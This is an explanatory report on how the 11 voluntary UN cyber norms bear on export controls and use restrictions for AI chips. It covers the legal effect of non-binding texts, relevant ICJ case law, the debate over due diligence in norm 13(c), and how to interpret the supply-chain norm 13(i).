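# Voluntary international norms and AI chips: how states interpret them and what restrictions they can support

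## What voluntary norms are and why AI chips are restricted

A voluntary norm is an agreed statement of how states should behave that creates no legal obligation by itself. United Nations member states have endorsed 11 such norms on the security of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers, networks, and their hardware and software. The norms date from 2015, seven years before the United States introduced its first broad controls on AI chips, and none mentions chips or export controls. In arguments over those controls, some governments still read the norms as supporting limits on the chip trade, while others read them as a reason to oppose such limits.

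### AI chips and the restrictions on them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models, usually in a data centre. Training a model involves adjusting billions of numbers inside it, and nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. An AI chip performs many thousands of these operations at once, far more than an ordinary computer processor, and has fast memory close by so that slow data transfer does not hold up the calculations. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands or more of these chips together.

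Very few firms can make AI chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's supply, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's most advanced ones. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the specialised memory the chips use. China has its own designers and manufacturers, including Huawei and SMIC, but a country that wants an independent supply has to match the leaders at every stage. A handful of governments can therefore limit what everyone else obtains. In 2019, for instance, the Dutch government did not renew the licence ASML needed to ship its most advanced type of machine to China.

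Governments also restrict chips because they are physical objects that customs officers can stop, whereas software and research papers can be copied freely. These governments usually give a military reason, which is that the processors that run commercial chatbots can also run intelligence analysis or help design weapons. Critics suspect that the governments want to hold back commercial rivals, and add that the controls keep poorer countries from getting computing power they need.

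The restrictions are of two kinds, export controls and restrictions on use. An export control is a national rule that forbids sending listed goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. A restriction on use applies to chips wherever they already are, or limits which chips a data centre may install. It may involve tracking, for example through location verification, which checks by technical means that an exported chip is in or near the place where its owner is authorised to keep it. It may also involve remote disabling, which lets a manufacturer or a government switch off a chip from a distance. A buying country may also restrict use by banning foreign chips from some or all of its own data centres.

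Real rules can mix the two kinds. The latest American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the rule as requiring, among other things, a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. This requirement is an export control in form, but it depends on who uses the chips remotely after the sale.

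### Treaties, customary law and voluntary norms

International law binds states mainly through treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement between states that they intend to be binding under international law. One example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which limits the trade barriers that members of the World Trade Organization may impose on one another. A member that breaks it violates international law, and other members can bring a complaint.

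Customary international law is unwritten. It forms when states generally act in a certain way and accept that the law requires or permits them to do so. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*, and they look for it in governments' official statements about the law. Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace*, for example, treats the legal views that governments submitted to a UN expert group as a significant contribution to *opinio juris* on how customary rules apply in cyberspace.

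States can agree on a voluntary norm, promise in public to follow it and criticise each other for departing from it, but the norm creates no legal obligations between them. UN members agreed in the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) that norms "do not replace or alter" states' binding rights and obligations, and that they provide additional guidance on what responsible behaviour is.

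Some norms refer to binding law. Under one of the 11, a state should not carry out ICT activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that damages another country's critical infrastructure. A state that did so would depart from the norm and break the law, but only the law would make the act illegal. The norm that matters most for chips is the supply-chain norm, number 13(i) in the 2015 list, which covers supply-chain integrity, malicious tools and harmful hidden functions. Under it, states should take "reasonable steps", but it doesn't refer to any existing legal duty to do so.

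### How the UN cyber norms arose

Russia first brought the subject to the UN General Assembly in 1998. Its draft became resolution 53/70, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (1999), which the Assembly adopted on 4 December 1998 and issued the following month. The resolution expressed concern that the new technologies might be used for purposes at odds with international stability, and it asked governments whether they thought international principles on the subject were advisable.

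Small expert groups did most of the work that followed. Between 2004 and 2021, the UN convened six Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), with experts from 15 to 25 states. They worked by consensus, so one dissenting expert could block a report. A January 2019 fact sheet, also titled *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications*, lists two failures, in 2004–2005 and 2016–2017. The other four groups agreed on reports, according to *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026).

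In *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, Kastelic (2026) traces the norms from a 2010 report that did little more than recommend a dialogue about them. In 2013 the experts concluded that international law applies to states' use of ICTs, but they still discussed law and norms under one heading. The group that finished in 2015 separated the two and wrote the 11 norms. Kastelic adds that delegates have continued to conflate voluntary expectations with binding rules, which is one reason to be careful when a government cites a norm as though it were law.

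In the 2015 United Nations report, the experts offered the norms as recommendations for states to consider. They wrote that norms reflect the international community's expectations and allow it to assess what states do and intend. They added that norms are not meant to restrict or forbid anything that international law otherwise allows. Later UN reports have repeated this point, which is directly relevant to chips.

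The UN General Assembly took up the report in resolution 70/237, which it adopted without a vote on 23 December 2015. The resolution called on member states to be guided by the report "in their use of information and communications technologies" (ICTs). Russia had introduced the draft on behalf of 25 states, including the United States and China, according to the committee report, the UN General Assembly's *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2015). Because the United States and China, the two countries with most at stake in the chip dispute, both sponsored the call, neither can easily dismiss the norms now. A government that switches off a chip by remote command is plainly using ICTs, but one that refuses an export licence for chips may not be, so anyone who applies the norms to export controls has to explain why they cover such refusals.

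The Assembly created an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) on a Russian initiative, which opened the process to all member states from 2019. The OEWG ran until 2021 alongside the sixth and last GGE, which had members from 25 states. That GGE explained each norm, with examples of how governments might put it into practice, in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). States now call these explanations the implementation guidance. The same report describes norms and international law as sitting "alongside each other", and mentions the possibility of new binding obligations, "if appropriate".

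A second OEWG met from 2021 to 2025. It reaffirmed the 11 norms, and Kastelic found no state that had explicitly opposed them on record. States disagreed about what should come next. Most of those that spoke on norms in 2023, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the United States, said the existing norms were sufficient and needed to be implemented. Iran, Pakistan and a few others thought voluntary norms were inadequate for the threat, while Russia and several co-sponsors proposed a concept for a binding convention.

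The working group adopted its final report on 11 July 2025, along with a plan for a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/16, *Open-ended Working Group* (2025), without a vote. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution endorsed the report and the arrangements for the new forum. After an organisational session in March 2026, the Global Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the voluntary norms among the subjects for 21 July. It also notes requests to avoid duplicating discussions of AI governance elsewhere in the UN.

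The new forum works in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference. It has kept the consensus rule, which EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* describes as giving every state a de facto veto. The United States and China would therefore both have to accept any agreed statement on whether a norm covers restrictions on computing hardware such as AI chips. Such a statement looks unlikely for now, so most of the evidence about what the norms mean will have to come from their existing text and from what individual governments say and do.

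### Three senses of "support"

A claim that a norm supports a chip restriction can mean three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The strongest form of support is *authorisation*. A norm would authorise a restriction if it gave a state a new legal right to impose it. An arms embargo ordered by the UN Security Council under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, for example, must be applied by member states even where a trade agreement would forbid it. Voluntary norms have no comparable force, since UN members themselves say that these norms leave their rights and obligations unchanged.

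A norm might instead contribute to a *legal defence*. If one member of the World Trade Organization restricts chips and another brings a complaint, the restricting state may invoke the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, which lets a state depart from trade rules to protect essential security interests. It might then cite the supply-chain norm as evidence that other governments share its concern about hidden functions in hardware. The norm might lend some weight to the argument, depending on the treaty's wording and how closely the norm matches the restriction, but it would not settle the case.

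*Political justification* is the weakest sense in law and probably the most common in practice. A government presents its restriction as responsible conduct by citing the norm to allies, its own parliament or the targeted country. UN members had something like this in mind when they agreed that norms let the international community assess what states do. A government that objects to the restriction can cite the same norm and argue that the restriction departs from it.

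A state does not normally need a norm, or any other international permission, to control its exports, because deciding what may leave its territory is part of its sovereignty. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state need not continue trading with another unless a treaty or some other specific legal obligation requires it. That exception is large, because most trading nations belong to the World Trade Organization, and the GATT generally forbids its members to ban exports to one another or restrict them through licences. A legal challenge to a chip control therefore has to identify a binding rule that the control breaks. A voluntary norm cannot cancel such a rule, nor can it make an otherwise lawful control unlawful, because norms are not meant to prohibit what international law allows. The serious questions about a norm are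 therefore mostly about whether it can help a state defend a control legally or justify it politically.

Restrictions on use are slightly more complicated. A country that bans foreign chips from its own data centres is regulating its own territory, much as an exporting country does. Remote disabling, however, can affect a chip in another country, and states reaffirmed in the 2025 UN General Assembly report that each has jurisdiction over the ICT infrastructure on its territory. A government that remotely disables a chip abroad may therefore need a legal basis that an ordinary export licence does not require, such as the consent of the country where the chip is located.

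To judge whether a particular norm supports a particular restriction, it helps to work in this order:

1. Establish the legal effect of the text that contains the norm. If it binds no one, authorisation usually drops out at once.
2. Read the norm's own words, together with any agreed guidance, and ask whether they cover the kind of hardware and conduct in question.
3. Find out how states interpret it, from their official statements and their practice. Governments that accept the same sentence may disagree about what it asks of them.
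4. Look at neighbouring texts. These include declarations on AI, UN resolutions that deal with access to computing power, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary arrangement whose members agree lists of military and dual-use goods and control them through national law.
5. Compare the actual restriction, as its legal text defines it, with the norm and separately with binding law. A measure can fit a norm well and still breach a treaty.

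## How to tell what legal effect a voluntary norm has

To determine a text's legal effect, lawyers ask whether the states that agreed on it intended to bind themselves legally. Its title does not settle the question. In 2009 Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum of understanding about their seabed claims. Governments often choose that form when they want to avoid making a treaty, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in 2017 that this memorandum was one. If states did not intend to bind themselves, the text creates no obligations by itself, but it may still affect how a court applies other law that does bind them.

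### Did the states intend to bind themselves?

The International Law Commission, a group of legal experts whom the UN General Assembly elects to help codify and develop international law, is drafting guidance on non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the first five draft conclusions as chair of the drafting committee. The test under them is the participants' intention, and a reader can look for it in this order:

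1. Look for an express statement that the text is, or is not, legally binding. A statement that it is not binding is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended.
2. Check whether anything else in the text contradicts the statement. A clause that sends disputes to a court, for instance, is hard to reconcile with a claim that nobody has legal obligations.
3. If there is no express statement, weigh the other evidence as a whole, including the wording, the circumstances in which the states adopted the text and what they did afterwards.

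The word "normally" was a compromise. Some members of the Commission wanted a clause declaring a text non-binding to create a presumption that the text was not binding. Others worried that states would then insert the clause and fill the rest of the document with what looked like legal obligations. Members also rejected the idea that a text is binding merely because it lacks such a clause.

A few documents are only partly non-binding. In *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, Santalova mentions two codes on maritime crime, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code, that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. It is therefore safest to check the disputed provision as well as the document as a whole.

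The ICJ's older cases are still the best guide to the third step. In *Aegean Sea* (1978), Greece relied on a communiqué, neither signed nor initialled, that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued after meeting in Brussels in 1975. According to the communiqué, they had decided that the ICJ should resolve their countries' dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. Greece then brought the case alone, arguing that Turkey had already consented. The judges said that a communiqué could be a binding agreement, depending above all on its actual terms and the circumstances in which the governments drew it up. Turkey had spoken throughout of going to the Court jointly, so the judges concluded that it had not committed itself to answer a case that Greece brought alone.

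In *Qatar v Bahrain* (1994), by contrast, the Court held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in 1990 to record what they had agreed about taking a territorial dispute to the Court. Bahrain's minister later said he had never intended to make a legally binding agreement. The Court replied that the minutes listed commitments the governments had accepted, and that a minister who had signed such a text could not afterwards say he meant only a political understanding. Intention in this area of law is therefore judged from the text and its circumstances, with little weight given to what a negotiator privately had in mind.

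### The ASEAN–China declaration as a worked case

The 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea is harder to classify because it looks rather like a treaty. China and the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed it, and they "undertake" in it to resolve their territorial disputes peacefully, through consultations and negotiations between the states directly concerned.

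The Philippines started an arbitration against China in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. China refused to take part, but it published a position paper arguing that the tribunal had no jurisdiction, partly because the 2002 declaration committed both countries to negotiation alone. Under the Convention, an agreement to settle a dispute by other means can prevent arbitration if it also excludes further procedures. The tribunal therefore had to decide whether the declaration was a binding agreement, and it did so in its October 2015 award on jurisdiction.

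The tribunal accepted that the declaration had some of the marks of a treaty, such as its formal structure and the signatures. China had also pointed out that treaties use the word "undertake" for legal commitments. But much of the text only reaffirmed obligations that the states already had, or described cooperation that they might explore. In 2000, during the negotiations, China's foreign ministry had described the planned code as a political document, not a legal one. After 2002 the same states spent years trying to negotiate a further code of conduct, which suggested that they did not think they already had binding rules. The tribunal concluded that they had not intended the declaration to bind them legally on how to settle disputes, and added that even a binding version would not have excluded arbitration.

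China's earlier description hurt its later argument. When a government cites a voluntary norm as law, its officials' statements about the text during negotiations are usually better evidence of its legal effect than what they say once they need it to be binding.

### The test applied to the UN cyber norms

The 11 UN cyber norms are much easier to classify. The experts who wrote them in 2015 called them voluntary and non-binding and used "should" throughout, and the UN OEWG repeated that description in its 2025 final report. No government signed them. The General Assembly's call for states to be guided by them did not make them binding, because the Assembly can generally only make recommendations.

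States' later conduct confirms this reading. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes a lasting split between states that want new binding rules and states that think existing law is enough. Neither group argues as if the 11 norms were already a treaty.

Whether a norm is legally binding affects how a state may respond when another state breaks it. Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks a binding rule must stop and repair the harm, and the injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts meant to make the wrongdoer comply. Mačák's *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* points out that breaching a non-legal norm brings no such responsibility. Homburger's *Conceptual Ambiguity of International Norms on State Behaviour in Cyberspace* also stresses that a state's available responses depend on whether the other side has broken the law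 or only a norm. A government that thinks a chip supplier's home state has ignored a voluntary cyber norm can protest, or stop doing things it was never obliged to do, but it cannot suspend its treaty obligations towards that state on this ground alone.

### Where the International Law Commission's work stands

The International Law Commission took up non-binding agreements in 2023. Forteau, its special rapporteur on the topic, proposed the first draft conclusions in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), but a UN funding crisis shortened the 2025 session and delayed the debate by a year. The drafting committee settled on five conclusions in May 2026. The Commission then adopted them provisionally, according to Santalova, who assisted its Russian member. The Commission finished its annual report on 30 July, according to its website. Governments began to debate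 it on 26 October in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, according to that committee's *Report of the International Law Commission*.

The conclusions still lack two important parts. The Commission has not yet drafted its list of indicators for finding intention when the text does not state it, and it has only begun to discuss the legal implications of non-binding agreements. Santalova expects proposals on both in 2027. Even when finished, the conclusions will not bind states, and the committee chose the phrase "elements of clarification" to make that clear. For now they are good evidence of how specialists think, but a lawyer who cites them should say that they are provisional.

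The draft definition describes a non-binding agreement as one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Fife explained that the words "as such" strike a balance between the participants' intention not to create legal obligations and the possibility that their agreement may still have legal relevance in other ways. A non-binding text can therefore acquire legal effect by several routes, each with its own conditions.

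### Evidence of customary law

A non-binding text can be evidence of a customary rule. Under the Commission's 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law, a resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule by itself, but it may help to prove that one exists or contribute to its development. The resolution's provision still has to match general practice and *opinio juris*.

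The ICJ had applied much the same test in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. States that considered these weapons illegal pointed to a long series of General Assembly resolutions, beginning in 1961, that condemned their use. The Court agreed that resolutions can sometimes be evidence of *opinio juris*, depending on their content and the conditions in which the Assembly adopted them. But several of these resolutions had passed with many negative votes and abstentions, and a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence. The Court found that the resolutions showed deep concern about nuclear weapons but did not establish that states regarded their use as illegal.

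In its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Islands, however, the ICJ treated a 1960 General Assembly resolution on colonial independence as a statement of customary law. The resolution declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and the Assembly had adopted it by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

The cyber norms have had even broader support, since the Assembly took up the 2015 report without a vote, but their content does not support a legal effect. States declared a right in the 1960 resolution, whereas in the cyber reports they recommended conduct and called it voluntary. A 2026 declaration on sea-level rise also contrasts with the cyber reports because, according to *The Landmark UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (Aitken 2026), it represents a consensus on legal questions, including whether flooded states remain states.

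Counting endorsements is a common error, because repeating a voluntary norm does not by itself make it law. Governments have reaffirmed the 11 norms in one UN report after another, but each time as voluntary. The repetition is good evidence that states accept the standard, and equally good evidence that they do not regard it as a legal obligation.

Compliance with a voluntary norm counts toward customary international law only if states comply because they believe the law requires it. Kenny (2023) notes that governments take many precautions simply as a matter of policy, and that such practice may be irrelevant to custom. A voluntary norm could still become custom later if enough governments began to describe it as law and acted accordingly.

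States can also turn a voluntary text into a treaty. Mačák gives nuclear safety as a precedent. Before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, the International Atomic Energy Agency had published non-binding guidelines on reporting accidents and providing help. States adopted two binding conventions on these subjects that September. The legal force comes from the new treaty, which binds only the states that join it.

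### Interpretation of a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account later agreements between the parties about what it means, and later practice that establishes such agreement. In another set of conclusions from 2018, the Commission said that such an agreement need not be legally binding. A voluntary text that records the parties' agreement can therefore affect how a treaty is interpreted.

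The conditions are fairly strict. The parties to the treaty must share the understanding, and it must concern how to interpret that treaty. In its case against Japan over whaling, Australia relied on International Whaling Commission resolutions that urged members to avoid lethal research methods. The ICJ observed in 2014 that many of the resolutions had passed without Japan's support, and it refused to treat them as an agreement on what the whaling convention meant.

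The UN cyber norms would meet the participation condition for most treaties, because all UN members have endorsed them. But states did not present the norms as an interpretation of any trade agreement, so a government that wanted to use them to interpret the GATT's security exception would also need to argue that they are relevant to it.

### Content for a duty of due diligence

A state with a due diligence duty must take reasonable steps to prevent a harm, but it does not break the law merely because the harm occurs. What counts as reasonable is often unclear, and a non-binding text can help clarify it.

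In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the ICJ held that customary law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. It said that non-binding norms, as well as binding ones, may help determine what due diligence requires, and it mentioned decisions that states take at climate conferences.

This works only if a binding duty already exists. In the climate opinion, the duty came from customary environmental law, and the non-binding decisions helped specify what it required. The UN supply-chain norm's call for "reasonable steps" cannot create such a duty by itself.

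### A promise by a single state

A government can sometimes bind itself by a public statement. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. During the case, the French president and his ministers announced that the tests planned for 1974 would be the last in the atmosphere. The ICJ held that these statements bound France, although no other state had accepted them or given anything in return.

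For a statement to bind a state, the speaker must have authority to commit the state and must show an intention to do so in clear and specific terms. Courts read such statements narrowly when they would limit a state's freedom of action. In 1975 Mali's president told a news agency that his government would accept a mediation commission's ruling on its disputed frontier even if the line ran through Bamako, Mali's capital. An ICJ chamber decided in 1986 that he had not bound Mali, in part because the two countries could easily have made an ordinary agreement but had not.

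A minister who says that a country is committed to the UN cyber norms is probably not making a binding promise, since the norms are explicitly voluntary. A public assurance that the government will never remotely disable chips in a named country would be more likely to be binding.

A related argument is estoppel, which may prevent a state from reversing a clear position if another state relied on that position and was harmed as a result. Santalova reports that members of the Commission were cautious about applying estoppel to positions states take in non-binding agreements.

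### Adoption into national law

A parliament or ministry can write a voluntary standard into its own law. The standard then binds the people and companies subject to that law, and courts can enforce it. The Wassenaar Arrangement depends on its members doing this. Governments have done something similar with parts of the cyber norms. Kastelic lists Costa Rica, Kenya, Brazil and Sri Lanka among the states that told the UN how they had integrated the norms into their domestic frameworks, and Russia submitted a review of how its legislation complied with them.

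An exporter who breaks a national licensing rule may go to prison even though the international text behind the rule is not legally binding. But other states gain no right under international law to insist that the rule remain, and the country that adopted it can normally repeal it.

### Norm 13(c): a legal duty or only a norm?

The dispute over norm 13(c) raises several of these questions. Under this norm, states should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used" for cyber operations that break international law. Suppose hackers use rented servers in one country to attack hospitals in another. The victim state sends the host state credible evidence, and the host state does nothing. The host state has plainly departed from the norm, but the victim state may take countermeasures for this failure only if the host state has also broken a legal duty.

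Under the 2021 implementation guidance, a state that knows of the activity, or has received notice of it in good faith, should take appropriate and reasonably available steps to detect, investigate and address it. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) adds that the guidance contains no duty to monitor everything that happens on a country's networks.

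The case for a legal duty starts with the ICJ's 1949 decision in *Corfu Channel*. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, killing 44 people, and the Court found that Albania had known about the minefield and failed to warn them. The Court relied partly on every state's duty not to "allow knowingly its territory to be used" in ways that violate other states' rights. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement by legal experts of the law on cyber operations, treats this duty as a general principle that applies to those operations too. On this view, the duty already existed, and states did not need to agree to it again for cyber operations.

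Some governments share this view. In the compendium of national positions that accompanied the 2021 GGE report, the Netherlands described due diligence as an obligation in its own right, and Japan said that states have such an obligation regarding cyber operations. But the United States said it had not found the state practice and *opinio juris* needed to support a general obligation. The United Kingdom thought that calling 13(c) a non-binding norm suggested there was not yet enough state practice for a specific customary rule.

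Kenny makes the fullest case against the duty. He argues that due diligence is always part of a more specific rule, and that in *Corfu Channel* this was the right of ships to pass innocently through coastal waters. When the Court considered the duty to prevent genocide in 2007, it warned that it was not setting a rule for every obligation to prevent something. States placed 13(c) among the voluntary norms in 2015 and 2021, and the first OEWG could not agree to include even non-binding language on due diligence in the main text of its 2021 report. Kenny also knows of no case in which a state defended its networks because it believed a legal duty of diligence required it to.

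States called 13(c) voluntary, which settles the status of the norm itself. The label does not rule out an older duty alongside the norm, because states also agreed that the norms leave their existing obligations unchanged. It is much better evidence against the narrower claim that a new customary rule for cyberspace has developed from the norm.

The arguments about how to read *Corfu Channel* are more evenly balanced. The Court listed the duty concerning territory separately from the freedom of maritime communication and described it as a duty of every state, so it is hard to confine the duty to ships. But later judgments tend to tie due diligence to a particular rule. UNIDIR cites the *Tehran Hostages* case, in which the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy, but the Court could rely on treaties about diplomats and consuls in that case.

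Specialists seem to be moving toward Kenny's view of the general theory. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings 2026) describes a shift over several decades from treating due diligence as an obligation in itself to treating it as a standard attached to another obligation. This does not decide the cyber question, because the duty in *Corfu Channel* might be the obligation to which the standard attaches. Ridings is now the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on due diligence, and the Commission debated her first report in July 2026. *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (Oyarzábal 2026) calls the subject one of the most complex in contemporary international law, and the Commission is years away from a final text.

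On the present evidence, norm 13(c) is not legally binding. States arguably have a separate legal duty with similar content, but this has not been established. The argument is much stronger against a state such as the Netherlands, which has publicly accepted the duty, than against the United States, which has not. If a state accepts the duty, a tribunal could use the 2021 guidance to decide what notice a host government needs and which steps are reasonable.

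Even this much depends on *Corfu Channel*, an old and authoritative judgment that closely resembles the norm. No comparable judgment supports the supply-chain norm. A government that claims there is a legal duty to keep hidden functions out of chips, or to keep supply chains open, will have to find that duty in a treaty or a separate rule of customary international law.

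## How to read the UN norm on supply chains and hidden functions

Norm 13(i), the supply-chain norm, has two sentences. Under the first, states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the "integrity of the supply chain", so that "end users" can be confident that ICT products are secure. Under the second, they should try to prevent the "proliferation" of "malicious ICT tools and techniques", and to stop anyone from using "harmful hidden functions".

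States have not agreed on definitions of these terms. A few delegations asked the OEWG to negotiate common definitions of cybersecurity terms, according to Kastelic, but its final report only proposed that states share their own views on terminology. Readers therefore have to interpret the norm much as lawyers interpret a treaty, from the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. The most useful context is the 2021 implementation guidance, the four paragraphs explaining this norm in the experts' report to the UN General Assembly.

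### Supply chains and end users

On a narrow reading, "reasonable steps" are ordinary security work at home, such as assessing suppliers and certifying products. On a broad reading, they include any measure a government can defend as a sensible response to a risk, even a refusal to trade. The examples in the 2021 guidance favour the narrow reading, because none restricts exports. But the experts wrote that reasonable steps "can include" these examples, so the list is not exhaustive.

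Not every measure can count as "reasonable". The experts explained in their commentary on norm 13(c), which covers the misuse of a state's territory, that reasonable steps use means that are "proportionate, appropriate and effective". If the same standard applies here, a government may go beyond the listed examples, but it should be able to show that its measure makes the supply chain more trustworthy.

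The phrase in the norm that matters most in arguments about export controls is "integrity of the supply chain". On the narrow reading, a supply chain has integrity if nobody tampers with products during manufacture, delivery or updating, so the phrase doesn't apply to export controls. On the broad reading, the chain also has to keep working, so a government that uses export controls to cut off a customer damages the chain's integrity and departs from the norm.

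The norm's wording supports the narrow reading. Its aim is confidence in the security of products, and a company that cannot buy a chip may still be confident that the chip is secure. Security engineers also distinguish integrity from availability, and the experts listed the two separately when they wrote of the "confidentiality, integrity and availability" of systems.

The best evidence for the broad reading is in the guidance, where the experts discussed steps to make the supply chain open and stable as well as to protect its integrity and security. Openness and stability are close to what an excluded buyer wants, but the experts listed them alongside integrity, which suggests that they saw them as additional aims. A government that opposes export controls therefore has a stronger case if it cites the guidance than if it cites the norm alone.

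"End users" is better read broadly here, as anyone who operates the finished product, including a cloud company, a ministry or a foreign AI developer, since the norm contains no limit on size or nationality and few consumers buy AI chips. The term might instead mean only consumers. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, an online explainer, groups "consumers and end-users" together as people who can press for secure products through what they buy. Exporting governments may not welcome the broad reading, because it makes a Chinese data-centre operator that lawfully buys American chips an end user whose confidence in those chips is part of the norm's aim.

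In the UN norm, the "end user" is the party at risk. Export-control officials use the same term for the party that finally receives the goods, and they investigate that party in case it poses a risk. A government therefore cannot rely on the shared term to show that the norm covers vetting buyers.

### Malicious tools and hidden functions

The phrase "malicious ICT tools and techniques" can be read narrowly to mean programs and methods designed to attack computer systems. The threats chapter of the 2025 United Nations final report mentions several, including ransomware, "wiper" programs that destroy data, and phishing. A broader reading covers anything that attackers use, whatever its original purpose. Supporters of the broader reading can point out that a program has no intentions, so the malice must come from its user. Banks, for example, hire security testers who use some of the same software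 as criminals.

Under the broad reading, the word "malicious" excludes almost nothing, since attackers also use email and ordinary laptops. A middle reading, which covers products whose main function is to break into systems, fits the UN discussions best. Under this norm, states have discussed the growing market in commercial intrusion tools, while accepting that governments could use such tools lawfully.

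"Proliferation" is an arms control term that suggests the spread of something dangerous to more holders, whether by sale, gift or theft. This word is the closest the norm comes to export control. In the 2025 report, states proposed taking steps to ensure that the "purchase, transfer, export or use" of commercial intrusion capabilities is consistent with international law. The proposal mentions exports only of those capabilities, and it relies on existing law as the standard.

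The phrase "harmful hidden functions" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the function must be secret and must damage the user's security. A backdoor, which lets an outsider into a system without the owner's knowledge, meets both conditions. An undocumented counter that helps engineers diagnose faults probably does not, because it is unlikely to harm the user. A remote off-switch described in the manual does not qualify either, even if it is harmful, because it is not hidden. On the broad reading, secrecy alone is enough, because users cannot have confidence in a product if its maker conceals what it does.

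The experts gave backdoors as their example and linked hidden functions to damage to systems, which supports the narrow reading. But they referred to functions and vulnerabilities that "may compromise" systems, so a government need not wait for actual damage. They also recommended prohibiting the "introduction" of harmful hidden functions, whereas the norm mentions only their use. A backdoor that nobody has yet activated therefore falls within the guidance. The most defensible reading is slightly broader and covers any secret function with a realistic potential to cause harm.

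Chips can contain hidden functions. *Supply Chain Security in the Cyber Age*, an earlier UNIDIR study by Demidov and Persi Paoli, described growing concern among governments and companies about compromised hardware and noted reports that attackers had inserted backdoors into it.

### What the 2021 guidance adds

The experts' first recommendation was a national framework for managing supply-chain risk. It should be "comprehensive, transparent, objective and impartial" and consistent with the state's international obligations. Risk assessments may consider various factors, including the benefits and dangers of new technologies.

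Suppose a ministry wants to keep one supplier's chips out of government data centres. To follow the guidance, it would publish its criteria, apply them to every supplier and examine the evidence about each. A ban that names one country and gives no reasons would fit the guidance poorly. The ministry might argue that a supplier's home law is an objective risk, for instance if it lets officials order the company to cooperate in secret. The guidance leaves room for this argument, but the ministry would then have to assess the home laws of suppliers from friendly countries in the same way.

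A risk framework of this kind protects buyers from unsafe products. In most export controls on AI chips, the exporting government trusts the chip but distrusts the buyer. The recommendation is therefore much more useful to a government restricting which chips its data centres can install than to one restricting chip exports.

On hidden functions, the experts suggested that states consider:

- requiring vendors to build in security from design to the end of a product's life
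- setting up independent and impartial certification
- protecting data and privacy by law
- prohibiting harmful hidden functions and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.

Certification could help both sides of a chip dispute. A buying country could have a suspect chip inspected, and an honest exporter could use the result to answer accusations. The certifier would have to be a body that both sides trust, since neither is likely to accept the other government's word.

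The passage on fair competition is the easiest to quote selectively. The experts called for more attention to how "all States can compete and innovate on an equal footing", so that ICTs can contribute to economic development and peace. The same sentence ends "while also safeguarding national security and the public interest". Governments that oppose chip controls will quote the first part, and those that impose them will quote the second.

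The sentence as a whole gives neither aim priority. It recommends that states pay attention to the subject and discuss it, which is less than either side might suggest, and does not call on them to guarantee equal access to any product. An exporting government could reasonably claim to have followed this recommendation if it had considered how its controls affect other countries' development and discussed the effects with them, but would struggle to make that claim if it had done neither.

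The experts mostly wrote in their guidance that states "can" take or consider these measures, so a state does not depart from the norm merely by not adopting one of them. They also reminded states that their efforts should comply with the UN Charter and other international law, so a government that breaches a trade agreement to secure its supply chain cannot claim to have followed the guidance in full. The passage on competition does not prohibit an otherwise lawful export control, because the experts repeated that norms are not meant to limit lawful action.

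### The checklist and the 2025 report

In 2023 states asked the OEWG's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, to draft a checklist for putting the norms into practice. The Voluntary Checklist of Practical Actions, annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the open-ended working group* (2024), lists eight actions for the supply-chain norm.

Six of the eight steps are for governments to take at home: a risk framework, good practices for suppliers, secure design with possible certification, data protection, a prohibition on harmful hidden functions, and partnership with the private sector. The other two, on fair competition and common approaches to supply-chain security, require international cooperation. Gafoor took nearly all of this from the 2021 guidance and a 2023 progress report, as the footnotes show.

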